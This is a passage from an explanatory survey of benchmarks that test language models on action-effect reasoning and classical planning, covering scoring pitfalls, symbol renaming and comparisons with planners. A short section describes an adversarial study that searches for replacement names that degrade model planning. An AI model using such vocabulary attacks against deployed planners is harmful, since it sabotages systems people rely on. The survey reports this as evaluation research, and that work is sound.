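Kokel and colleagues avoid rewarding a model for copying the old state by asking only which atoms become true and which become false, and they give credit only if both lists are complete and correct. Copying the old state would mean answering that nothing changes, which scores zero. *ACPBench* has yes-or-no questions, so the team drew them evenly from four groups of atoms: those that stay true, those that become false, those that become true and those that stay false. Copying the old state gives the right answer only for the first and last groups, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

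The baseline for every score is random guessing, which averages 50% on yes-or-no questions and 25% on questions with four options. Guessers' scores vary more when there are fewer questions. With 130 yes-or-no questions, about 95% of pure guessers would score between 41% and 59%, so a score of 57% is weak evidence that a model does better than guessing.

A model can score much higher without reasoning if the test is unbalanced. At the start of the three-block problem, 16 of the 18 ground actions are impossible, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 89% on questions about whether randomly chosen actions are possible.

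Guessing can also earn points on open-ended questions. For the next-action question, Kokel and colleagues calculated that a random choice among the possible actions would be correct 39% of the time in Blocksworld, 49% in Visitall, where a robot has to visit every cell of a grid, and 3% in Alfworld. A score of 40% would therefore be barely above chance in Blocksworld but far above it in Alfworld. When they asked which action can never become possible, OpenAI's o1-mini gave eight correct answers, all of them "None", so a model that always answered "None" would have got those right too.

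For applicability questions, the scoring rule can change a result a great deal. Suppose the correct list of actions at the start is pick-up(B) and unstack(C,A), and a model lists only pick-up(B). Under exact matching it scores zero. Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of actions in both lists by the number in at least one, gives it 1/2. If the model had listed both correct actions and the impossible pick-up(A), its Jaccard score would be 2/3.

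Listing an impossible action is arguably a worse mistake than omitting a possible one. A planner that misses a possible action may fail to find a plan, but one that includes an impossible action may produce a plan that doesn't work. Kokel and colleagues therefore considered a rule that gives partial credit for incomplete lists but none for invented actions. Under this rule, the score of their best model for this question, o1-preview, rose from 44% to 57%. Mixtral 8x22B rose from 10% to 38%, so much of its low score came from leaving actions out.

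A model can also lose marks by misreading a numbering convention. In a validation question that Kokel and colleagues print, the first impossible action is fifth in the list, but the stored answer is 4 because they count from zero. The question doesn't mention this, so a model has to infer it from the worked examples in the prompt. When o1-preview got a validation question wrong, its answer was off by exactly one in 86% of cases. Some of those answers were too high and others too low, so confusion about where to start counting can't explain all of them.

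### Small errors over long sequences

Exact matching becomes very strict when the sequence is long. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, at random, and never recovers from one. The chance that it gets a whole sequence right is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Steps | Sequences with no mistake (%) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 94 |
| 50 | 61 |
| 200 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 |

A model that fails 39% of 50-step questions may still be applying the rules correctly at 99% of steps. We can check by looking at where its first mistakes happen. If they are spread out as a constant 1% error rate predicts, the model is probably making occasional slips. If they cluster on one type of action, such as unstack, it has probably misunderstood a rule. If they become more frequent towards the end, it may be losing track as the text gets longer.

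The same calculation can also be evidence of a model's accuracy. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic, a domain in which an elevator carries passengers between floors. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of getting every step right would be about 1 in 35 million. The error rate would have to be about 1 in 2,500 for an even chance. The plan may have been easier to write than its length suggests, because elevator plans repeat the same few kinds of move, and a plan can be valid even if the model never worked out the full state at each step. But all 1,729 actions had to be possible in the order the model gave them.

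### What wrong labels would do

All of this depends on the labels being right. Suppose that 1% of the labels in a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, and that the label errors have nothing to do with the model's errors. When the model's answer and the label disagree, one of them is wrong, and the label is more and more often the culprit as the model improves:

| Model's true accuracy (%) | Disagreements in which the label is wrong (%) |
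|---|---|
| 90 | 8 |
| 99 | 50 |
| 99.9 | 91 |

For the model with 99% accuracy, we could no longer tell whether the model or the label was wrong when they disagreed. With 1% of the labels wrong, a perfect model would score 99%, so it would be hard to tell apart from one that makes a few real mistakes.

The result would be much worse if the actions were unreliable. Suppose each action had a 1% chance of going wrong in a way the question did not mention, and the labels recorded what actually happened. After 50 actions, only about 61% of the labels would match the state that the rules predict. A model that applied the rules perfectly would score about 61% on exact matching, the same as a model that made mistakes in 1% of its steps in a noise-free world.

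A STRIPS test can still contain bad labels, for example because of a misprint in the domain file, a planner's false report or an ambiguous English template. Anyone can find and correct these mistakes by working through the actions in a disputed question again. Grading can also introduce errors. Some benchmarks have a language model judge the open-ended answers, which Kokel and colleagues consider unreliable. They instead wrote a program to mark each type of question, but it has to find the answer in the model's text. It reads only the first answer it finds, so a model that gives a wrong answer and then corrects itself scores zero.

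## What question-by-question tests of language models have found

Researchers have tested language models on questions like these since 2020. At first they trained small models on thousands of questions, then tested them on larger worlds or longer sequences. From about 2023 they mostly tested general-purpose models, with a worked example or two in the prompt. Results from before 2025 are now of only historical interest, because developers have long since replaced the models. The early experiments had the advantage that researchers knew exactly which questions their models had trained on.

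### Small models trained on the questions, 2020 to 2022

Banerjee, Baral and colleagues (2020), in *Can Transformers Reason About Effects of Actions?*, tested RuleTaker, a version of the language model RoBERTa that another team had trained on if-then rules written in English. RuleTaker answered yes-or-no questions about those rules with 99% accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues asked it about actions in Blocksworld, in Logistics, in a harbor where cranes and robots move containers, and in a "generic" domain of randomly generated actions. It scored between 48% and 58%, which is close to guessing. One likely reason is that an if-then rule only adds conclusions, while an action also makes some facts false and leaves the rest unchanged.

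They then trained RoBERTa on 100,000 questions about actions. Of these, 40,000 had yes-or-no answers, 30,000 asked for a number ("How many robots are unloaded?") and 30,000 asked for a name ("Which container is on top of pile 12?"). Some models got passages that spelled out the effects of each action in English, and others had to work out the effects from the examples. The test worlds were larger than any in the training set. In Blocksworld, for instance, the smallest worlds had two towers and the largest had six. These are the scores on yes-or-no questions about the largest worlds:

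| Worlds in training | Rules in the passage? | Blocksworld (%) | Logistics (%) | Harbor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | yes | 85.3 | 71.3 | 73.4 |
| Smallest | no | 83.0 | 68.9 | 76.2 |
| Medium | yes | 82.3 | 99.9 | 73.9 |
| Medium | no | 90.9 | 99.9 | 77.4 |

The written rules slightly lowered scores in the harbor domain and, in Blocksworld, for the model trained on medium worlds. They should have helped everywhere if the models had been applying them. The rules mattered more for long sequences. A model trained on single actions in Logistics and tested on five-action sequences scored 98% on yes-or-no questions with the rules and 75% without them.

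The type of answer also made a large difference. The Blocksworld model, trained with the rules on sequences of up to three actions, scored 93% on yes-or-no questions about five actions and 95% on counting, but only 60% on questions whose answer was a name. Counts in a small world are small numbers, so a model can often get them right even if it tracks the state only roughly.

He, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *TRAC*, stripped the setting down further. They wanted a "clean-room" test, in which a model could fail only by misunderstanding actions and not by misreading the English. They used the STRIPS update rule and stated the assumptions outright: actions are deterministic and noise-free, unlisted atoms are false, and different objects have different names. Their Blocksworld has five colored blocks and no hand, so a single action moves a block from one place to another. There are four tasks:

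- Projection: is this statement true after these actions?
- Executability: can someone carry out these actions in this order?
- Planning: do these actions achieve this goal?
- Goal recognition: are these the opening moves of a shortest plan for this goal?

Each combination of task and sequence length had 15,000 questions, evenly split between true and false. The questions never stated the rules, so a model had to learn them from the answers. The table shows RoBERTa's scores after training on sequences of one to three actions. GPT-2 and T5, two other language models of the time, scored within five points of RoBERTa in the first column.

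| Task | Same kind of question as in training (%) | More blocks (%) | Four actions (%) | Five actions (%) | New block names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 87.4 | 58.2 | 71.9 | 69.8 | 85.1 |
| Executability | 99.7 | 87.9 | 82.5 | 79.8 | 99.0 |
| Planning | 87.6 | 80.4 | 61.7 | 56.3 | 91.8 |
| Goal recognition | 96.8 | 79.7 | not tested | not tested | 94.7 |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell almost to chance on projection when there were more blocks on the table, and on planning when the action sequence was longer, so it had not learned rules that hold for any number of blocks. It had learned that a block's color doesn't matter, since giving the blocks new names hardly lowered its accuracy.

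Even the 87% on projection may overstate the model's ability. The questions weren't balanced between atoms that change and atoms that don't, so copying the old state would have given a fair number of correct answers.

Another comparison tested models trained only on questions about a single fact. They scored 93% on single facts in projection, but 73% when a question joined two facts with "and". If a model judged each fact separately and its mistakes were independent, it would get both right about 87% of the time, so joining the facts caused additional errors.

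### General-purpose models in 2023 and 2024

Once models such as GPT-4 could follow instructions, researchers stopped training a model for each test. PlanBench, from 2023, has eight tasks set mainly in Blocksworld. It is better known for asking models to write plans, but one task gives a model a sequence of actions and asks it to reason about the result.

*ACPBench* is much broader, with seven tasks in 13 domains. It includes the applicability, progression, validation, reachability and landmark questions described earlier, plus one on whether an action can ever become possible and one on whether a plan contains unnecessary steps. The IBM team tested 22 language models and OpenAI's o1 models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

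GPT-4o, given two worked examples and told to reason step by step, averaged 78.4% on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. Its weakest task was validation, at 52.5%. Every validation question has the same four options: the sequence contains a malformed action, contains an impossible action, runs but misses the goal, or is a valid plan. The model has to follow the whole sequence to choose between them. The o1-preview model averaged 87.3%, and its lowest score on any task was 63.1%. The o1 models brought no notable improvement on yes-or-no questions.

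The IBM team also trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on questions from eight of the domains. It then did about as well as the large models, and it improved on the five domains left out of its training. Some of the large models' errors in 2024 may therefore have come from a lack of exposure to this kind of question, which a little training can fix.

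ActionReasoningBench, by Handa and colleagues, came out the same year and focused on long action sequences. It has 3,498 test questions in eight domains, with up to 19 actions before the question. The models averaged about 74% when asked whether particular facts hold after the actions, 66% for the whole state, 59% for which actions are executable and 62% for the effects of an action. Kokel and colleagues point out two weaknesses. Combining a long sequence with another task in one question makes it hard to tell where an error came from, and a language model graded the open-ended answers.

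Its most striking result is that GPT-4o scored 0% and o1-preview 18.4% on questions involving ramifications, the indirect effects that follow from a general constraint and aren't in any action's lists. In the three-block example, a writer could remove every mention of "clear" from the four schemas and instead state once that a block is clear when nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it. The model would then have to infer that lifting C makes A clear. The low scores aren't evidence that the models failed to apply STRIPS rules, because plain STRIPS has no general constraints.

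### Open-ended questions

A model that can pick the possible action out of four may still be unable to list all the possible actions, and a planner needs the list. That was the reason for the open-ended questions that Kokel and colleagues wrote. They tested 15 models, including two open-weight models from OpenAI called GPT OSS. These are the scores of six of the larger ones:

| Question | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek V3 (%) | o1-mini (%) | o1-preview (%) | DeepSeek R1 (%) | GPT OSS 120B (%) |
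|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 78 | 76 | 70 | 89 | 77 | 79 |
| Next action | 55 | 47 | 64 | 80 | 36 | 78 |
| Validation | 62 | 56 | 78 | 26 | 53 | 70 |
| Reachable atoms | 32 | 32 | 60 | 66 | 24 | 68 |
| Landmarks | 29 | 12 | 38 | 56 | 20 | 49 |
| Shortening a plan | 54 | 65 | 44 | 46 | 52 | 5 |
| Applicability | 25 | 21 | 38 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Reachable actions | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 13 |

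Of the six models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 answer without a long chain of reasoning, and the other four reason first. Most of the models did best on progression questions, which take one application of the update rule. Applicability questions are just as mechanical, since they require checking only the preconditions, but no model got half of them right.

The test's limit of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on each response pushed scores down. A reasoning model can use up 1,000 tokens before it reaches an answer, which may be why R1 did worse than V3 on six of the eight questions. Kokel and colleagues raised the limit to 4,000 for the GPT OSS models, but GPT OSS 120B still got nothing right on applicability.

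The second is the English wording. Kokel and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 the same questions with the PDDL files added to the English description. Its progression score rose from 76% to 88% and its applicability score from 21% to 32%, so some of its mistakes came from the description and not from the reasoning. (They note that anyone who has the PDDL files could simply run a planner.)

o1-preview sometimes missed that stacking a block makes that block clear, a mistake that may have the same source. In the three-block plan, pick-up(A) deletes clear(A), and stack(A,B) adds it back in the next step. In everyday English, a block in the hand is already clear because nothing is on it, so a reader would see no change. Everyday usage doesn't explain other mistakes, such as missing that taking a picture leaves a rover's camera uncalibrated, or wrongly claiming that sending rock data to the lander empties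 the rover's store of rocks.

The few correct answers about unreachable actions were also less impressive than they look. Of o1-preview's 16, nine were "None" and four noted that a block can't be stacked on or unstacked from itself. Five of DeepSeek V3's six correct answers also involved a block and itself. All the models almost always failed to find actions that were impossible because of how the world as a whole was set up, such as unloading an airplane at a place with no airport.

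### One planning ability or two

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues found two separate abilities using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. They used the 1,040 open-ended questions as the exam.

Huang and colleagues tested open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters from three families, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite. Most took the exam three times: answering directly, reasoning step by step, and reasoning with a set of files for notes on states visited and dead ends. The researchers did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, because of the cost and because they wanted others to be able to repeat the work. GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps suggests that larger models handle single steps far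 more reliably than these do, but this study can't show whether they also handle reachability and landmarks better.

The simplest version of the method gives each student one ability, θ, and each question one difficulty, b. The probability of a correct answer is:

```
p = σ(θ − b),   where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one who is two units above it has an 88% chance. If there are two abilities, we have to decide how they combine. They might make up for each other, or a question might need both:

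```
abilities can make up for each other:   p = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − b)
a question needs both:                  p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)
```

For a student with θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −1, and a question with every difficulty at zero, the first formula gives an 88% chance of a correct answer, because the strength outweighs the weakness. The second gives 0.95 × 0.27, or about 26%, because the weakness holds the student back.

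Huang and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers at a time, fitted each version to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the hidden ones. The error measure in the table is largest for confident wrong predictions.

| Version | Prediction error (lower is better) | Hidden answers predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 84.7 |
| Two abilities that can make up for each other | 0.353 | 84.7 |
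| Two abilities, both needed | 0.325 | 86.1 |
| Four abilities, all needed | 0.319 | 86.3 |

A second ability helps only if a question needs both. Further abilities add little, since going from one ability to two gives 85% of the improvement of going from one to four.

They also rely on AIC and BIC, two standard formulas that penalize a version for each extra parameter. Both favor two abilities, but BIC's result is fragile because its penalty grows with the sample size. The published figures only work out if the sample size is 9, the number of language models compared, although those models gave about 28,000 answers across three exam conditions. With a sample size of 10 or more, BIC would have favored one ability. The case for two therefore rests mainly on the predictions, where the gain is real but modest.

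Huang and colleagues call the ability behind applicability, progression and validation "operational reasoning". They call the ability behind reachability and landmarks "structural enumeration", because those questions are about what can or must happen across all the states a plan could pass through. Choosing the next action and shortening a plan don't depend strongly on either ability.

The two abilities responded very differently to size and to extra reasoning. The table gives the estimated change in each, on the same scale as θ:

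| Change | Operational ability | Structural ability |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (one unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning with note files instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved the operational ability but had no effect on the structural one. The operational ability rose by 1.81, which would raise a 50% chance to 86%.

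Raw scores on reachability still rose. With step-by-step reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model named an unreachable atom correctly 57% of the time, while the average over all the models was 29%. Since every question needs both abilities, better operational reasoning can account for that gain in the statistical model. In the results from Kokel and colleagues, o1-preview also scored twice as high as GPT-4o on reachable atoms and nearly twice as high on landmarks. Reasoning before answering seems to help on these questions, at least in larger models.

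The same Qwen model scored 93% on validation and 39% on applicability, while DeepSeek R1, a stronger system, had scored 53% and 5%. Huang and colleagues allowed Qwen up to 32,768 tokens, which supports the suspicion that the 1,000-token limit had lowered R1's scores.

One of their failed answers shows what goes wrong on structural questions. In a Logistics problem with three airports, the model had to name an action that can never become possible, such as unloading the airplane at a certain location that has no airport. It instead chose a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately. The model had correctly noted that an airplane can only fly between airports, but it inferred which places were airports from the airplane's location, although the problem listed them. Its notes included a reminder to check for other airports, but it never did.

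### Producing an answer and recognizing one

Huang and colleagues also compared the open-ended questions with the yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions from *ACPBench*. These are average scores over the models:

| Question | Open-ended (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Yes or no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 45.5 | 49.2 | 71.3 |
| Progression | 46.0 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| Reachable atoms | 29.1 | 72.1 | 75.2 |
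| Landmarks | 24.5 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| Applicability | 15.5 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| Reachable actions | 2.9 | 65.6 | 62.5 |

They conclude that answer options hide a weakness in structural enumeration, because the model doesn't have to search for the answers itself. That fits the reachability and landmark rows. But the biggest gap is in applicability, which they class as an operational question. Compounding errors explain part of this gap, so it need not all reflect a missing ability. The starting state of the three-block example has 18 ground actions to check, and a model that judged each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get the full list right only about 40% of the time.

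Researchers took parts of the work away from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to find out which part of a structural question the models can't do. In one version, the model wrote a program to enumerate the states and a computer ran it. In another, the prompt contained a correct and complete list from a planner. For a question about reachable atoms, the list included every atom that can become true, so the model only had to name one missing from it.

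| Question | Step-by-step reasoning (%) | Model writes a program (%) | Complete list in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable atoms | 56.9 | 35.4 | 70.0 |
| Landmarks | 53.8 | 22.3 | 52.3 |
| Reachable actions | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| Applicability | 39.2 | 27.7 | 43.8 |
| Progression | 76.2 | 13.1 | 74.6 |
| Validation | 93.1 | 55.4 | 94.6 |

The programs usually failed because the model mistranslated the problem into code or enumerated the wrong states. The enumeration was correct on 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the final answer was correct on all 325.

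Supplying the complete list helped with reachable atoms but hardly at all with the other two structural questions, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion that it raises structural ability depends largely on one type of question. Results on landmarks improved more, to 65%, when the model could review its own failed attempts and try again.

Listing only about half of the reachable atoms in the prompt lowered the model's accuracy on that question to 37%, from 55% in a matching run with no list. The model presumably treated atoms missing from the list as unreachable, applying the closed-world assumption where it doesn't hold. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

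### Probes of the models' hidden states

While a language model processes a text, it represents it internally as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was valid. Separately, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, to predict the same thing. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, and the models' own judgments were right 50% of the time. The cases divide up like this:

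| | Model's judgment right | Model's judgment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

They call the 32% "externalization failures", meaning that the hidden state contained the right verdict but the model didn't output it. Progression had the most, at 45%, and the probe was right 88% of the time on those questions. On landmarks and reachable actions the probe was right only about 58% of the time, so the hidden state held less information for the model to output.

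The result shows that the hidden states carry some information about whether an answer is valid, and that the models' stated judgments don't make full use of it. It is weaker evidence that the models "know" the answer. Unlike the models, the probe was trained on labeled examples, so it may have picked up superficial features that valid answers tend to share. The experiment does not test whether the models use the information that the probe finds.

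If the probe's verdicts and the models' judgments were unrelated, we would expect 33% in both cells of the table's top row and 17% in both cells of the bottom row, which is almost exactly what happened. A model that had the right verdict but sometimes misreported it should agree with the probe more often than that. The models' 50% is also strange, because they averaged between 62% and 85% on the ordinary yes-or-no questions. The way the experiment asked for a judgment may have made the models look worse than they are.

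Huang and colleagues also checked whether a complete list of reachable atoms or actions corrected more of the models' wrong answers when the probe had been right than when it had been wrong too. It should have, if the models already encoded the right verdict on the questions where only the probe had been right. The list corrected 12% of those questions and 14% of the ones where both had been wrong, a difference well within chance.

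## Whether language models can produce valid plans, and what renaming the symbols shows

A model that writes a plan has to choose an action at every step and work out the state that the action leads to. Li and Kingsford (2026), in *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, call these action selection and state prediction. A question about a given sequence of actions tests only state prediction, while a request for a plan tests both.

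A valid plan is good evidence that the model can predict states. Every action in it was possible in the state where it was taken, so the model can't have been wrong about the state in any way that mattered to those actions. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since picking six actions at random from the 18 in the three-block example would produce the six-step plan about once in 34 million tries. But the plan is evidence about only one path, and the model could be wrong about what happens in states off that path.

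An invalid plan is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to track the state or failed to search well. A solver that tracks the state perfectly but chooses at random among the possible actions will find the six-step plan only once in 216 tries on average. We can sometimes tell the two kinds of failure apart. If a model writes pick-up(B), stack(B,C) and stops, the search has failed, because both actions are possible but they leave A under two blocks and the goal unmet. If it writes unstack(C,A), pick-up(B), it has probably failed to track that the hand is still holding C.

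In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave 40 solvable problems in five domains to four models that don't reason at length before answering, including GPT-4o. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the problems. Of the failed plans, 89% contained an impossible action, and only a few could be carried out but missed the goal.

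This suggests that tracking was the main weakness, but the count exaggerates it. A plan is counted as missing the goal only if every action's preconditions were met, and a long plan usually includes an impossible action before it gets that far. A model that can't find a route to the goal may also write down an impossible action because it would be convenient.

The researchers also ran a version in which the model acted one step at a time and could ask for the current state. An impossible action ended the attempt. The best score fell to 40%. The models asked for the state before only 7% of their actions, even though the instructions advised them to ask when unsure.

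### PlanBench and the scrambled Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) shaped this debate with a benchmark built from planning-competition domains. Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Given the rules in English and one worked example, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34% of them. When asked to predict the state after a given sequence of actions, it was correct 32% of the time. Poor state tracking, rather than poor search, could therefore explain many of its invalid plans.

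Valmeekam and colleagues were also concerned about the names. "Pick up" and "on the table" connect the problem to everything a model has read about blocks, so a model might write a plausible plan without using the rules in the prompt. They therefore made versions in which misleading words or random strings replaced the names. In one such version, the schema for unstack might look like this:

```
(:action qvx
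  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (jrt) (wop ?x) (kel ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (wop ?y) (zub ?x)
               (not (jrt)) (not (wop ?x)) (not (kel ?x ?y))))
```

Here kel stands for "on", wop for "clear", zub for "holding" and jrt for "handempty". A planner solves the renamed problem exactly as it solved the original, because it only compares names with each other. A person who applies the rules with a pencil also solves it the same way, though probably more slowly.

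*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that by September 2024 the best language model without long reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 63% of ordinary Blocksworld problems. No such model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, a version in which the symbols are renamed with misleading words. Even when the prompt included the translation back to the original names, GPT-4 reached only 10%. Many researchers concluded that these models were retrieving plans that looked right rather than working them out.

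OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview weakened that conclusion. It solved 98% of the ordinary problems, 53% of the Mystery problems and 37% of a new version with random strings. But it solved only 24% of 110 larger problems that used ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps each.

o1-preview also did badly on problems with no solution. When the researchers added an impossible condition to the goal of 100 Blocksworld problems, it recognized 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Recognizing that a goal is unreachable requires ruling out every path, whereas a valid plan requires finding only one. The four models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested also struggled, recognizing an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts.

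### Newer models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp carried out the most demanding comparison, released in November 2025 and revised in 2026 to add newer models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, and these problems are much larger than PlanBench's. Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, such as a code interpreter or a planner. A problem counted as solved if VAL accepted the plan, however long it was.

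For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners for up to 30 minutes per problem. LAMA is a common baseline in studies of language models, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers then replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string and ran the language models again. Renaming doesn't affect the planners' scores.

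| System | Solved with original names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Recent results contradict the claim that language models can't plan. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20 problems with the original names and none when random strings replaced them. GPT-5, released four months later, solved 205 with the original names and 152 with random strings.

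Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more problems overall than the best planner, and its performance relative to the planners varied widely by domain. It beat all three planners in four domains and trailed the best of them in the other four. It did especially well in Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Spanner, which involves collecting spanners and tightening nuts. Plans in both domains repeat the same few actions. In Rovers, where several vehicles divide the work of collecting samples and sending data, it solved 16 problems and LAMA solved 34.

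### What renaming tests

If a model relied only on the rules in the file, renaming the symbols would not affect its score, except by making the text harder to read. A drop in the score therefore shows that the names were helping. After the renaming, DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of the problems it had solved, GPT-5 lost 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%.

A small drop is harder to interpret, because a model may recognize the domain despite the new names and draw on anything it has read about it. Google's models expose their reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues could check for this. Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. It never recognized the other four.

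| Domain | Recognized? | Original names (of 45) | Random strings (of 45) | Best planner (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | yes | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile | yes | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban | yes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport | yes | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Childsnack | no | 44 | 40 | 31 |
| Miconic | no | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | no | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| Spanner | no | 45 | 44 | 38 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven problems in total in the domains it recognized and seven in those it didn't. If recognition explained its strong performance with random strings, it should have done much worse in the unrecognized domains. A resemblance could still have influenced the model without being mentioned in its reasoning text. Even so, the results in the unrecognized domains are the best evidence that the model can plan from the rules alone.

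We shouldn't read much into the smaller differences. Each model had one attempt per problem, and some scores went up when the names became meaningless. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 Spanner problems with the original names and 41 with random strings.

A large drop in performance after renaming doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't follow the rules. Random strings take more tokens to write and to reason about. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the scrambled problems and sometimes hit its 65,536-token limit, so it may have failed some problems because it ran out of tokens.

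The choice of replacement names also matters. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested whether models could work out the state of a game several moves ahead from its formal rules, which requires tracking the state but no search. Across 35 games, scrambling the names lowered performance only mildly. Ordinary dictionary words with the wrong meaning lowered it more than placeholders or random strings did. Low scores on Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading words, may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to ignore what a word normally means.

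*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) searches for the replacement names that lower planning scores the most. These names also sharply lowered the scores of models with different designs, above all in Blocksworld. Asking a model to translate the names back into meaningful ones could reverse part of the loss. In one domain, this request raised the share of disguised problems that OpenAI's o4-mini solved from 60% to 98%. GPT-4 had gained almost nothing from a ready-made translation, so o4-mini seems to have had a planning ability that the names were hiding.

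Partial renaming gives a more gradual picture. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with a growing share of the action and predicate names replaced:

| Names replaced (%) | Problems solved (of 40) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 19 |
| 75 | 15 |
| 100 | 16 |

The model always attempted a plan, and the extra failures were malformed or impossible actions. Some of these may have been errors in vocabulary rather than in tracking the state, because the checker rejected any action whose name wasn't in the renamed file. For example, a plan failed if the model understood the problem but wrote "unstack" where the file had a meaningless word.

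The study is small, and its worked example contains a worrying error. The example starts with all the blocks on the table and an empty hand, and gives stack(a,b) as a one-step plan for putting a on b. The hand has to pick up a first, so the shortest plan has two steps.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes that a model that succeeds with meaningless names gradually builds up a meaning for each name as it reasons, based on how the rules use it. This would explain why models that reason at length handle renaming much better than models that answer directly. It also fits Gemini's heavier use of reasoning tokens on scrambled problems.

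### Long plans and what they cost

Several of the models that Corrêa and colleagues compared wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, though writing such a plan doesn't always require tracking the full state.

In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually unstacked every tower onto the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. The six-step plan for the three blocks has this form. With this strategy, no block needs more than four actions, so a plan for 477 blocks has fewer than 1,908 steps, and the model hardly needs to search. It also needs to remember much less, because it never has to work out the full state between steps. It only has to copy each old tower from top to bottom and each new tower from bottom to top without mixing up the blocks.

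Like GPT-5's long elevator plan, such a plan is therefore weaker evidence of state tracking than its length suggests. To produce it, the model must still understand the rules well enough to see that the strategy works, and carry it out without mistakes.

The language models need far more computing resources than the planners. The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips. In the 2024 study of o1, the planner Fast Downward took about 0.27 seconds per problem on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds and cost about $42 per 100 problems.

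A planner that runs out of time returns no plan, whereas a language model may return an invalid plan that looks as good as a valid one. Anyone who wants to use the model's plan has to check it first, which is easy only if the problem has a formal description.

### Letting a planner do the search

People who just need a correct plan can divide the work. A language model is good at reading English, and a planner is good at search, so the model can write the PDDL files and hand them to the planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built such a system. One model turns the English description into a domain and a problem file, and other calls to the model repair errors that the planner or a validator reports. The table compares it with the same models working alone on four PlanBench sets, two of them with disguised names:

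| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone (%) | GPT-5.4 with planner (%) | Gemini 3 Flash alone (%) | Gemini 3 Flash with planner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Obfuscated deceptive Logistics | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

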